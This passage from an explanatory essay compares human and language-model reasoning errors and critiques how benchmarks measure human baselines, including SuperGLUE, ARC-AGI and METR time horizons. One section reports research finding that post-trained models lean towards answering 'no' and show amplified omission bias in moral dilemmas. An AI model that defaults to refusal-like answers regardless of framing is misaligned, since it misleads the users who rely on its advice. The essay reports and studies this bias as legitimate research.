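Persuasion might not explain the whole result either. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the task, a group of six has only about a 43% chance of including someone who solves it, so some groups would have had to work out the answer together. But the 9% comes from just 32 students. If the true rate were nearer 25%, more than three-quarters of the groups would have started with someone who knew the answer.

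The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning works as it should in groups. Mercier told Big Think that "reasoning evolved for argumentation". On this account, people produce weak, one-sided arguments for their own views because they expect others to challenge them, but they are much more demanding when they judge someone else's argument. A person solving a puzzle alone has only the weaker part of this process, producing arguments, because nobody else is there to judge them.

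Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested part of this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. People solved problems and gave reasons for their answers, then judged what they thought were other people's reasons. For one problem, the reasons were secretly their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it supported a wrong answer. This shows that people can catch mistakes they have just made if they think the mistakes are someone else's. Whether human reasoning evolved for this purpose is less clear and difficult to test.

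Besides argument, institutions such as auctions can improve people's reasoning, even when the participants are rivals and nobody is trying to explain anything. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports experiments in which people faced the selection task in competitive auctions instead of discussions. They learned as much as people in ordinary groups and applied what they had learned to new problems. The researchers attribute this to the feedback from gains and losses and to the information that participants could draw from one another.

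These results concern tasks where someone can demonstrate the right answer. When a group has to set an insurance premium, no one can demonstrate which figure is right, and the members may follow whoever speaks first.

Writing also helps people who work alone. Few people could reliably add 34957 and 70764 in their heads, but on paper they can add one column at a time and check the carrying. A diagram can similarly help with probability problems. In the study where medical students got 42% of the problems right with natural frequencies, they got 60% right when they saw the numbers in a tree diagram. The tree splits the patients into ill and healthy, then splits each group into those who test positive and those who test negative. A calculator that prompts the doctor for the base rate helps even more, because the doctor no longer has to remember that it matters.

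A check by a second person catches many of the remaining errors. Ulery and colleagues compared different examiners' decisions on the same fingerprints and found that an independent second examination would have caught every false match in their study and most of the missed matches. This works because examiners rarely make the same error on the same pair. A second check helps little when both people make the same error, as when two doctors both ignore base rates.

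Institutions can also get things wrong for a long time. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the repetitions. Peer reviewers and journals had accepted many doubtful findings, and it took hundreds of psychologists to measure the problem. Researchers have, however, reproduced errors on the selection task, the Linda problem and base-rate problems many times, although the rates vary with the wording and the people tested.

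### Three standards under one name

"Human reasoning" can therefore mean at least three things: what one person does without help, what a trained expert does with tools, or what a community achieves when its members correct one another. Results on the medical problem differ widely among the three. Only 23% of the people in the 2014 study solved it unaided. Medical students using a tree diagram solved similar problems 60% of the time. The medical profession has known how to solve it for generations, and its journals have twice published the correct answer along with the number of doctors who got it wrong.

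A system that got half of such problems right would do better than most doctors without help, worse than the students with a tree, and far worse than the methods in a statistics textbook. Someone could truthfully call it either superhuman or below human level. The ceiling claim, that a model cannot surpass the people behind its data, is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the model can do no better than a typical one of them working alone, or no better than everything they have worked out together over centuries. No individual has ever come close to the second limit, if it exists.

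Published text is closer to a record of the community than to a sample of individuals thinking alone. When 47 people got the medical problem wrong in 2014, the published article gave the right answer and reported theirs as mistakes. Textbooks, proofs and reference works go through the same kind of selection, as authors throw away failed attempts, editors cut bad arguments and later writers correct earlier mistakes. Someone who learned about the medical problem by reading would see the correct answer far more often than someone who learned by asking doctors.

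Editing and review filter out errors unevenly. Much of the web is comments and posts that nobody edited, and popular errors can survive in print for centuries. Even specialist reviewers miss a lot. Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, who found fewer than three on average.

This affects both reasons for expecting a limit given by Blake, whose forum question introduced the ceiling claim. Human error supports the claim less than he thought, because the text contains fewer mistakes than its writers made. But his other point, that text records little of the thinking behind it, becomes stronger. Editing removes the mistakes and the objections that led the author to notice them, so a reader sees the corrected proof but often has no example of how to find the mistake.

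## Which human errors models learn

The text that models learn from still contains many errors, and we can predict which ones a model is likely to learn. Errors that most writers share should survive training because they are the majority answer in the text, while errors that vary from one writer to the next should mostly disappear from the model's output, at least at a low sampling temperature. Later training on checked results should remove errors where answers can be checked, as in arithmetic and logic, and have much less effect elsewhere.

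Famous puzzles such as Wason's card problem are a poor test of this prediction, because a model may only need to recall a published answer. Researchers who want to know how a model reasons have to write new problems.

### Believable conclusions

Suppose someone argues that all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students, but people often accept it. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form whose conclusion is that some students are professors. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason better when their existing beliefs support the correct inference.

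In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote three types of new problems and gave them to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The easiest type was to find the right ending to sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models were both accurate on these, and content had no detectable effect. On arguments like the one about students, both tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. People and models also tended to do worse on the same individual arguments.

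The third task was a version of Wason's problem in which both people and models had to choose exactly two cards. People did no better than chance overall, though those who took longer did better. The models generally scored higher than people, and realistic rules improved their scores even more than people's.

Models could share people's belief bias without having copied it from bad arguments. A model learns from ordinary text which statements are plausible. If that knowledge influences its judgement of whether a conclusion follows, the model will show this bias even if every argument in its training data was valid. People may make the error for a similar reason.

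A more recent test found that the bias had nearly disappeared in some models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They measured the bias as each model's accuracy when logic and plausibility agreed minus its accuracy when the two conflicted. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and plausibility agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The strongest models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.4, had gaps of less than 2 points, while the largest gap was 46.9. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model that works through a problem before it answers, had a gap of 28 points, so training a model to reason does not reliably remove the bias.

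These gaps don't measure belief alone, because half the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Poddar and colleagues grouped these with the syllogisms that had unbelievable conclusions. A model that too readily called strange arguments invalid would get the invalid ones right and the valid ones wrong, which would look like belief bias. Researchers are still working on belief bias, however. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a contest that used 960 syllogisms and rewarded systems both for accuracy and for ignoring whether a conclusion was believable.

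### Intuitive answers that came and went

Suppose a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. When asked how much the rice cooker costs, many people subtract $40 from $200 and answer $160. The right answer is $80, since the food processor then costs $120 and the total is $200.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tested models on 150 puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and 50 trick questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. The earliest and smallest models mostly gave wrong answers other than the tempting one. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 86.7% of the puzzles. Of the later models, ChatGPT answered 79.5% of all 200 questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 97% correctly.

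These models are old, but the pattern is still informative. A model needs some ability to make the human mistake, because it has to recognise which numbers people are tempted to subtract. A rising rate of human-like errors can therefore be a sign of progress. GPT-3 had also learned more than its answers showed. It gave the tempting wrong answer to 72% of the trick questions, although it had the relevant fact every time Hagendorff and Fabi checked. Asking it to think step by step raised its score on the puzzles to only 18%, but when it first saw 45 examples with correct answers, it got 77.5% of all the questions right.

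It is less clear why the later models improved, since OpenAI did not publish the details of their training. Hagendorff and Fabi thought general training in step-by-step reasoning was a more likely cause than training on these particular puzzles. If so, the result fits the prediction, because anyone can check the answer to a puzzle about the price of a rice cooker.

A broader comparison supports the prediction more directly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, more advanced models tended to give more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. On questions about preferences, such as which gamble to take, more advanced models tended to answer more like people.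 Probability theory gives right answers to the belief questions, but nothing comparable settles how much risk someone should want to take. The researchers did not vary the training, however, so this pattern could have other causes.

Models can also retain human errors in technical subjects if experts make them in print. Scientists often treat a result with a *p*-value of 0.049 as a finding and one with 0.051 as no finding, although the evidence is almost equally strong. Statisticians call this habit dichotomania. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude share it at the common thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10. Textbooks warn against the habit, but it still appears in many published papers, and no automatic check penalizes a model for it.

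### Biases stronger in models than in people

We can learn little from a model's error rate about its resemblance to people unless we know how often people make the same error. Knipper and colleagues (2025), quoted in a USC Libraries guide, found that models were susceptible to cognitive biases between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. Without human figures for the same problems, we can't tell whether the models did better or worse than people.

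Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, they showed a stronger omission bias, which *CogBias* (2026) defines as judging harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions.

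Omission bias is not clearly an error, since many moral philosophers think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which is harder to defend. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call and help and when you ask whether to stay on the call rather than help, though no moral theory could recommend both answers.

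The evidence here suggests that post-training caused the biases, although a low sampling temperature could by itself amplify a human bias, by turning a 60% preference for doing nothing into doing nothing every time. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version that had only been through pretraining did not. Neither did Centaur, a model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. So the model may not have learned its omission bias from human text, even though the bias points in the same direction as the human one. Raters who prefer cautious advice could have taught it. This comparison covers only one family of models.

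Other studies complicate the result. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude both chose to act in a trolley problem where 39.2% of people chose to do nothing. The models' choice matched the majority's and did not show omission bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers could shift when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not hold.

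Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined why models favour "no". If the options always appear as "yes or no", a model that favours "no" might be favouring the word, the last option or the act of rejecting a proposal. Huang separated these by swapping the order of the options, asking both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and replacing the words with neutral labels. The study ran about 1.35 million trials with 20 moral dilemmas on ten recent models, some at several levels of reasoning.

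Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the strongest pull towards "no". When "yes" came first, the pull was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, of which 0.70 came from the word "no" and 0.21 from its being listed last. If "no" came first, the two effects would oppose each other, leaving a pull of 0.49. Sonnet 4.5 had no detectable preference for rejecting proposals as such.

GPT-5.6 Luna had almost the opposite problem. Swapping "approve" and "oppose" barely changed its decisions, so it would have passed an ordinary test. With neutral labels, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. More reasoning reduced this to 0.22 and greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no", but every configuration had at least one measurable bias of this sort. The most effective remedy was to drop the answer format. When models stated their decisions in their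 own words and a second model classified them, the results agreed closely with numerical ratings of the same choices.

Huang's results make the "no" bias look more like a fault in how models respond to forms and less like a moral attitude. Huang tested only models, so the results don't show how the newest ones compare with people.

### When the answer is an unlikely sentence

A model trained to predict text may also make errors that have no clear human counterpart. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors by asking what next-word prediction would make difficult. They expected models to do worse when the right answer was improbable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

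One task was to decode messages written in rot-13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet. You decode every message the same way, by moving each letter back 13 places. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and only 13% when it was a jumble of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' theorem, the same rule that gives the right answer to the medical-test problem:

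*P*(answer | message) ∝ *P*(message | answer) × *P*(answer)

One of the coded sentences should decode to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word, "bjy", as "own", although "own" would be "bja" in this cipher. A system that applied the cipher perfectly would rule out "own" and answer "owl", however unlikely "owl" was in context. A model that is slightly unsure of the cipher could still favour "own". To use invented numbers, suppose it gives "bjy" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", and treats "own" as 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The odds in favour of "own" are then (0.01 × 1,000) to (0.95 × 1), or about 10.5 to 1.

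The doctors who answered 95% ignored a base rate that should have changed their answer, whereas GPT-4 seems to have relied on one that should have made no difference. This was a reasonable strategy given its uncertainty about the cipher, since it would also help a model read a message with a typing error. A human reader might also misread "owl" as "own". But a person who can move letters back 13 places can also move them back two, and GPT-4 was much worse with the two-place cipher than with the 13-place one, which appears in texts about 60 times as often.

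GPT-4 also did better on other tasks when they were common on the internet. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which people mention far less often. For number lists, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which texts mention about equally often. It could sometimes multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it never succeeded at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

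*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, found much higher scores but a similar pattern. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap widened when the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with *i*. It also sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on a rare task, even when it got nearly everything right.

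Since o1 dates from 2024, its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A model that can write and run a short program should solve either cipher easily. The studies support the prediction that training on checked results helps with tasks whose answers can be checked. They also show that effects of the original training can remain after developers add a new goal.

### What the errors do to the human yardstick

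Errors can be inherited from people, amplified beyond the human rate, or peculiar to models, and each affects the comparison with people differently.

When a model learns human errors, human performance is too low a standard for judging it. If people and a model each judge 60% of a set of syllogisms correctly and fail on the same ones, the model has reached human level but is still wrong 40% of the time. People who review its work will probably miss many of those mistakes because they would have made the same ones.

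When a model amplifies a human bias, comparing it with humans can be useful, as it was for Cheung and colleagues. But testers need to compare how often each answer occurs. A model that always chooses what 60% of people choose would get full marks on a test that scores agreement with the majority, and the score would hide how much less its answers vary than people's.

A test designed around human weaknesses can miss errors that only models make. Nobody would normally check whether a person who can sort words alphabetically can also sort them backwards. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests made for people tend to reveal the strengths models share with us but miss the weaknesses that are unique to models. Such tests can still find these errors if testers vary details that shouldn't matter. The moral dilemmas came from research on people, but testers had to reverse the question to expose the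 preference for "no".

Judging a model by its resemblance to people can also penalise it for reasoning well. Poddar and colleagues ask whether excellent logic is worth pursuing in language models, since it doesn't bring them closer to human reasoning. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's small belief bias counts against it, though the small bias is plainly an advantage if the purpose is to work out what follows from the premises.

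Removing a bias does not always improve a model. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts work well in many situations, so developers should decide which to keep by how well they work in practice. Belief bias is a reasonable example. Someone who hears that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals is right to reject the conclusion that whales walk, even though it follows from the premises. Rejecting it is a mistake only if the question was whether it follows.

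### Whether to expect full rationality

The LessWrong post *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* argues that rationality in language models is incidental. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing text, sensible or not. A model that learns chess this way gets the same reward for predicting a losing move as for predicting a winning one. When a language model reasons well, it is imitating good reasoning, and it may start imitating something else at any moment. The post's main example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which responded to a user with what looked like anger.

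One commenter replied that a model often has to predict the result of someone's reasoning from text that leaves out the steps. It could do this by any method that works, even one unlike the writer's. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the actress who can play an error-prone person without being one.

The author accepted that models would become more rational as they improved, but saw no guarantee that every way they could fail would disappear before they became as capable as people. Another commenter observed that no computer can be perfectly rational, because none could carry out all the necessary calculations. If "fully rational" means perfectly rational, the post's title is true of people and every possible AI, so the claim isn't specific to models trained on human text.

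The claim that good reasoning is fragile is more interesting, and GPT-3's failures on trick questions give it some support, since the model had the facts it needed to answer them. But the argument depends on pretraining not rewarding correct answers, and training on checked results does reward them. The author acknowledged such work in a footnote but thought it was still far from how chatbots worked.

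The post also describes post-training as the stage that adds rational behaviour to an unpredictable system. Results from the moral dilemmas suggest that it can also make a model less rational, since Llama 3.1 acquired its preference for "no" only after it became a chatbot. Developers who want a more rational model therefore can't assume that all its mistakes come from human text.

The author's final point, that AI irrationality won't look like human irrationality, has held up better. It fits GPT-4's trouble with a two-place cipher and Sonnet 4.5's attachment to a word, but not belief bias, where people and models even had trouble with the same arguments.

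## How human baselines are measured

Comparing a model's mistakes with people's requires testing people, and the result depends heavily on which people are tested. Cunningham quotes two human scores from the 2021 paper that introduced MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The latest model score Cunningham gives is 84%, more than double the student's score but below the medallist's. Each baseline comes from a single person, so we can't tell how a typical student or a typical medallist would have done.

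### Recruiting and paying the test-takers

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers made the human baselines for two popular tests of language understanding. SuperGLUE consists of ten English tasks, and SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. By 2023, specialised systems had beaten the human score on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

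*SuperGLUE* (2019) measured human performance on six of its tasks using workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The workers first practised on up to 30 examples. Only those who scored at or above the median took the real test, so the baseline describes roughly the better half of the people who tried. For another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, workers needed only 65% on 20 practice examples to qualify. A stricter cut-off would probably have raised the human score without any change in the test.

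Workers on those six tasks earned an average of $23.75 an hour, while the 2,257 workers on ReCoRD, a reading task in the same collection, earned an average of $3.60. The ReCoRD workers scored 91.7, and the best system scored 96.4. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain part of this gap. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a new test at a higher rate of pay.

Time limits also affect human scores. Workers on the first version of SQuAD were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. Someone reading at that pace will sometimes pick the wrong phrase when another minute would have been enough to find the right one. Workers on the second version had about a minute per question.

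People also tend to answer fewer questions than the systems do. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0 comes from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The best score among the five leading systems was 92.4. The standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 percentage points, so a different 100 questions could easily have moved it by more than the gap. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that the systems were better, though they may have been.

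### An average, a vote or a pool

After people answer the questions, researchers combine their answers into one number. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language tests, describes several methods. Some researchers average the individual scores, some take a majority vote on each question, and some measure how often people agree with one another. Others add an "expert" score, typically by testing people who helped make the test.

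Suppose five people each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, and at least one person is right on almost every question. A model that scores 90% would beat the average person but lose to the majority vote. If the five people tend to make the same mistakes, the vote helps less.

The human scores in the SuperGLUE results mix these methods. On most tasks, the score comes from a vote of five workers, but on the task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it is an average of individual scores. The human row in the results therefore combines the performance of a group with that of a typical individual.

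Pooling people can raise the figure further. François Chollet's abstract puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In *H-ARC* (2024), ten people from the internet tried each puzzle, with three attempts each. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten succeeded. This is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but much weaker evidence of how many one person can solve. Even if each person had only a 20% chance of solving a given puzzle, at least one of the ten would solve it 89% of the time.

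Extra attempts raise a human score just as they raise a model's pass@k. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), people had three attempts at each puzzle, after two very easy practice puzzles with unlimited attempts. A model allowed only one attempt would be at a clear disadvantage.

The human baseline for the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles used in competitions came from just two people, who scored 97% and 98%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that together they solved every puzzle. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on another hidden set. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes this as the first time a model passed the nominal human baseline, although both human testers had scored higher.

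### Four human scores on one test

Chollet and colleagues wanted a firmer baseline for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. They tested 407 people, from a wide range of occupations, in a conference room. They paid participants $115 to $150 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. None of the background details they recorded, such as experience in mathematics or programming, clearly predicted how well people did.

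The results include four figures that someone could call the human score:

- 62% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, including attempts at many puzzles that did not make it into the final test.
- 66% appears to be the same measure for the final puzzles only.
- 75% appears to be the average success rate per puzzle.
- 100% is the share of final puzzles that at least two people solved.

The second and third figures can differ because more people tried some puzzles than others. Suppose two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try a hard one and four solve it. Six of the 12 attempts succeed, or 50%, but the puzzles' success rates of 100% and 40% average 70%.

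The 100% figure needs the most care because Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, which guaranteed a perfect score by this measure. The rule is sensible for a test of what people can do, because it removes broken or impossible puzzles. But between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so the 100% is their collective result. A model that scored 70% would be above two of these human figures and below the other two.

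The lower figures also have problems. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a participant who looked at one briefly and moved on was counted as failing it. The $5 bonus gave participants a reason to skip hard puzzles, since they could earn more in 90 minutes that way. Any such skipping would lower the first three figures but not affect the fourth.

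Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, used the opposite filter. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, explain that its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected those the models got right. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the test came out in early 2025. The models' low scores were partly a result of how the questions were chosen, just as the perfect human score on ARC-AGI-2 was. One person would probably not do well on the whole test either, since some of the questions concern ancient Palmyrene script and the tendons of hummingbirds.

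Readers can allow for these choices only if they know about them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models in chemistry and biology, developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Weak areas across the industry included example questions and details of how developers got the best performance from their models.

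### When people write the answer key

A human baseline also depends on which answers are counted as correct. Declerck and colleagues found a test item with a passage explaining that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer key lists "true", so a person or model that understands the passage will be marked wrong.

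Enough such errors can make a test rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the key is wrong on ten. A model that gets everything right scores 90%. A model that makes the same ten mistakes as the key and five others scores 95%, though it is right on only 85 questions. This could happen if the training examples contain the same mistakes as the key. Declerck and colleagues also point out that systems can pick up accidental patterns linking the training examples to the test answers, which the people in a baseline have no way to find.

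Tests written by experts can also contain many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, and addressed errors in 42% of them. An error in a problem does not always make the answer key wrong, but some of a model's failures on the earlier version were not reliable evidence that its mathematics was wrong.

In mathematics, a proof can show that the answer key is wrong. It is less clear what could show this when the question is whether a remark is supportive or a joke is dark. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions, each with one official answer, from each of nine tests of social judgement, moral judgement and common sense. They asked 117 people to rate the possible answers on a scale from 0 to 100, then checked how often the ratings agreed with the key. Agreement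 averaged 69.7%. It reached 88% on simple ethical questions but was 45% on the test of supportive language, where guessing would have scored 50%.

One of the remarks in that test was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The answer key lists it as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69.4 out of 100 on average. The raters may have lacked context, since whoever labelled the remark might have seen the conversation it came from. But if most readers find a remark fairly supportive, it is odd to mark them wrong. A model that scored 95% on this test would be far above the human baseline, but it would mostly be predicting what the people who wrote the key thought.

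Ying and colleagues chose tests with subjective questions, so their 69.7% is not an estimate of the error rate in answer keys generally. For questions like these, they recommend comparing a model with the whole spread of human answers, including how unsure people are. They call a model "human-like" if it matches this spread and "human-level" if it matches or exceeds people's accuracy.

Cunningham argues that a sentence in ordinary language has a given meaning if and only if the average person believes it does. On this view, human agreement determines the right answer rather than just providing evidence for it. A model can still outscore individual people on a test of meaning by always giving the majority's answer, but it cannot discover that the majority was wrong about what a sentence meant.

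This seems right for everyday words but not for all language. In contract law, for example, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, even if the average person thinks it means something else. Cunningham allows for something like this when he notes that a model can beat amateurs on a test if experts supply the answers.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has about a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several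 times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To find the horizon, METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). An AI agent then attempts each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve has the form

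*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *b* is 1. The model will then succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is two hours if we want it to succeed half the time, but only 30 minutes if we want it to succeed 80% of the time.

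The professionals have an average of about five years' experience, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are new to the task, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is tiny and biased towards METR's own peers. Testing skilled people is reasonable if the aim is to measure how long skilled people take, but the small sample is a weakness because one unusually slow or fast person can considerably change a task's measured length.

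The longest tasks have the least human data. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. These long tasks matter most for evaluating the strongest models, which can do most of the short ones. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

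Even measured times can mislead, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours each and a third gives up after ten. The task counts as four hours long, although the third person would have needed more than ten. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for failed attempts, and they rose by 28–47%. In another test, all the human times were assumed to be wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another. That changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours or 23.

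The rate of progress is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. This makes sense, because if every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon doubles too and the trend stays the same. The trend could be wrong if the errors vary with task length, for example because stronger people attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

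The 50% threshold stays the same even for tasks that people often fail. If only half of the professionals finish a ten-hour task and a model finishes it 40% of the time, the model misses the threshold but is nearly as reliable as they are. METR has given little weight to the human success rates because its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing models with these imperfect rates would still be better than requiring the same reliability at every task length. That would be a fairer comparison, but the result would depend even more on how hard the testers had tried.

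The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

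METR updated its measurements in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) whose title says that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks whose lengths are estimates, so measured times are probably still scarce for the longest tasks. METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Because people judge the results, the score on that task depends on what those particular researchers find useful.

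### Exams made for people

Even a good baseline on a sound test doesn't settle what we can infer from a model's high score. We can reasonably expect a law graduate who passes the bar exam to be a competent lawyer, although the exam covers only part of the job. Riemer and Peter argue that this inference works for people because the understanding they need to pass carries over to legal practice. A passing score shows that a model can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but not that it can counsel a nervous client.

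An exam can be short because abilities tend to go together in people. Examiners test the skills on which candidates differ and leave out those that nearly everyone has. A driving test doesn't check whether the candidate knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, because any adult knows it. We would have to check this in a machine that passed the same test, because a model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-4, for example, performed differently when sorting words forwards and backwards.

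A model may also pass a test in a way its designers never considered. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* notes that biases in the data of many popular language tests let even simple systems score artificially high. A person might occasionally guess from the wording of a question too, but a model can learn thousands of these patterns in training and use them all at once.

Researchers can test whether AI models' scores on such an exam predict anything else by giving many models the exam and then having experienced lawyers judge the models' work on real cases. If the models with higher scores also did better work, the exam would be a useful guide to that kind of work, even if the models had passed it in a way no student would. The test would have to use models, because decades of results from law graduates cannot show whether a model's score predicts the quality of its work. Riemer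 and Peter therefore go too far when they conclude, as a general rule, that such an exam measures only an AI's performance on the exam itself.

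## When a comparison with people is fair

An exam score measures performance, which can differ from competence, meaning what the test-taker is able to do. A student may do well by cheating without knowing the subject, or know it and fail because of panic.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers who study people allow that someone can fail a test despite having the ability it measures, or pass without having it. Researchers who study language models tend to look only for the second case. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a reasonable wish not to treat models as human, but it can lead to the opposite mistake of judging models by human standards without a good reason, which they call anthropocentric bias.

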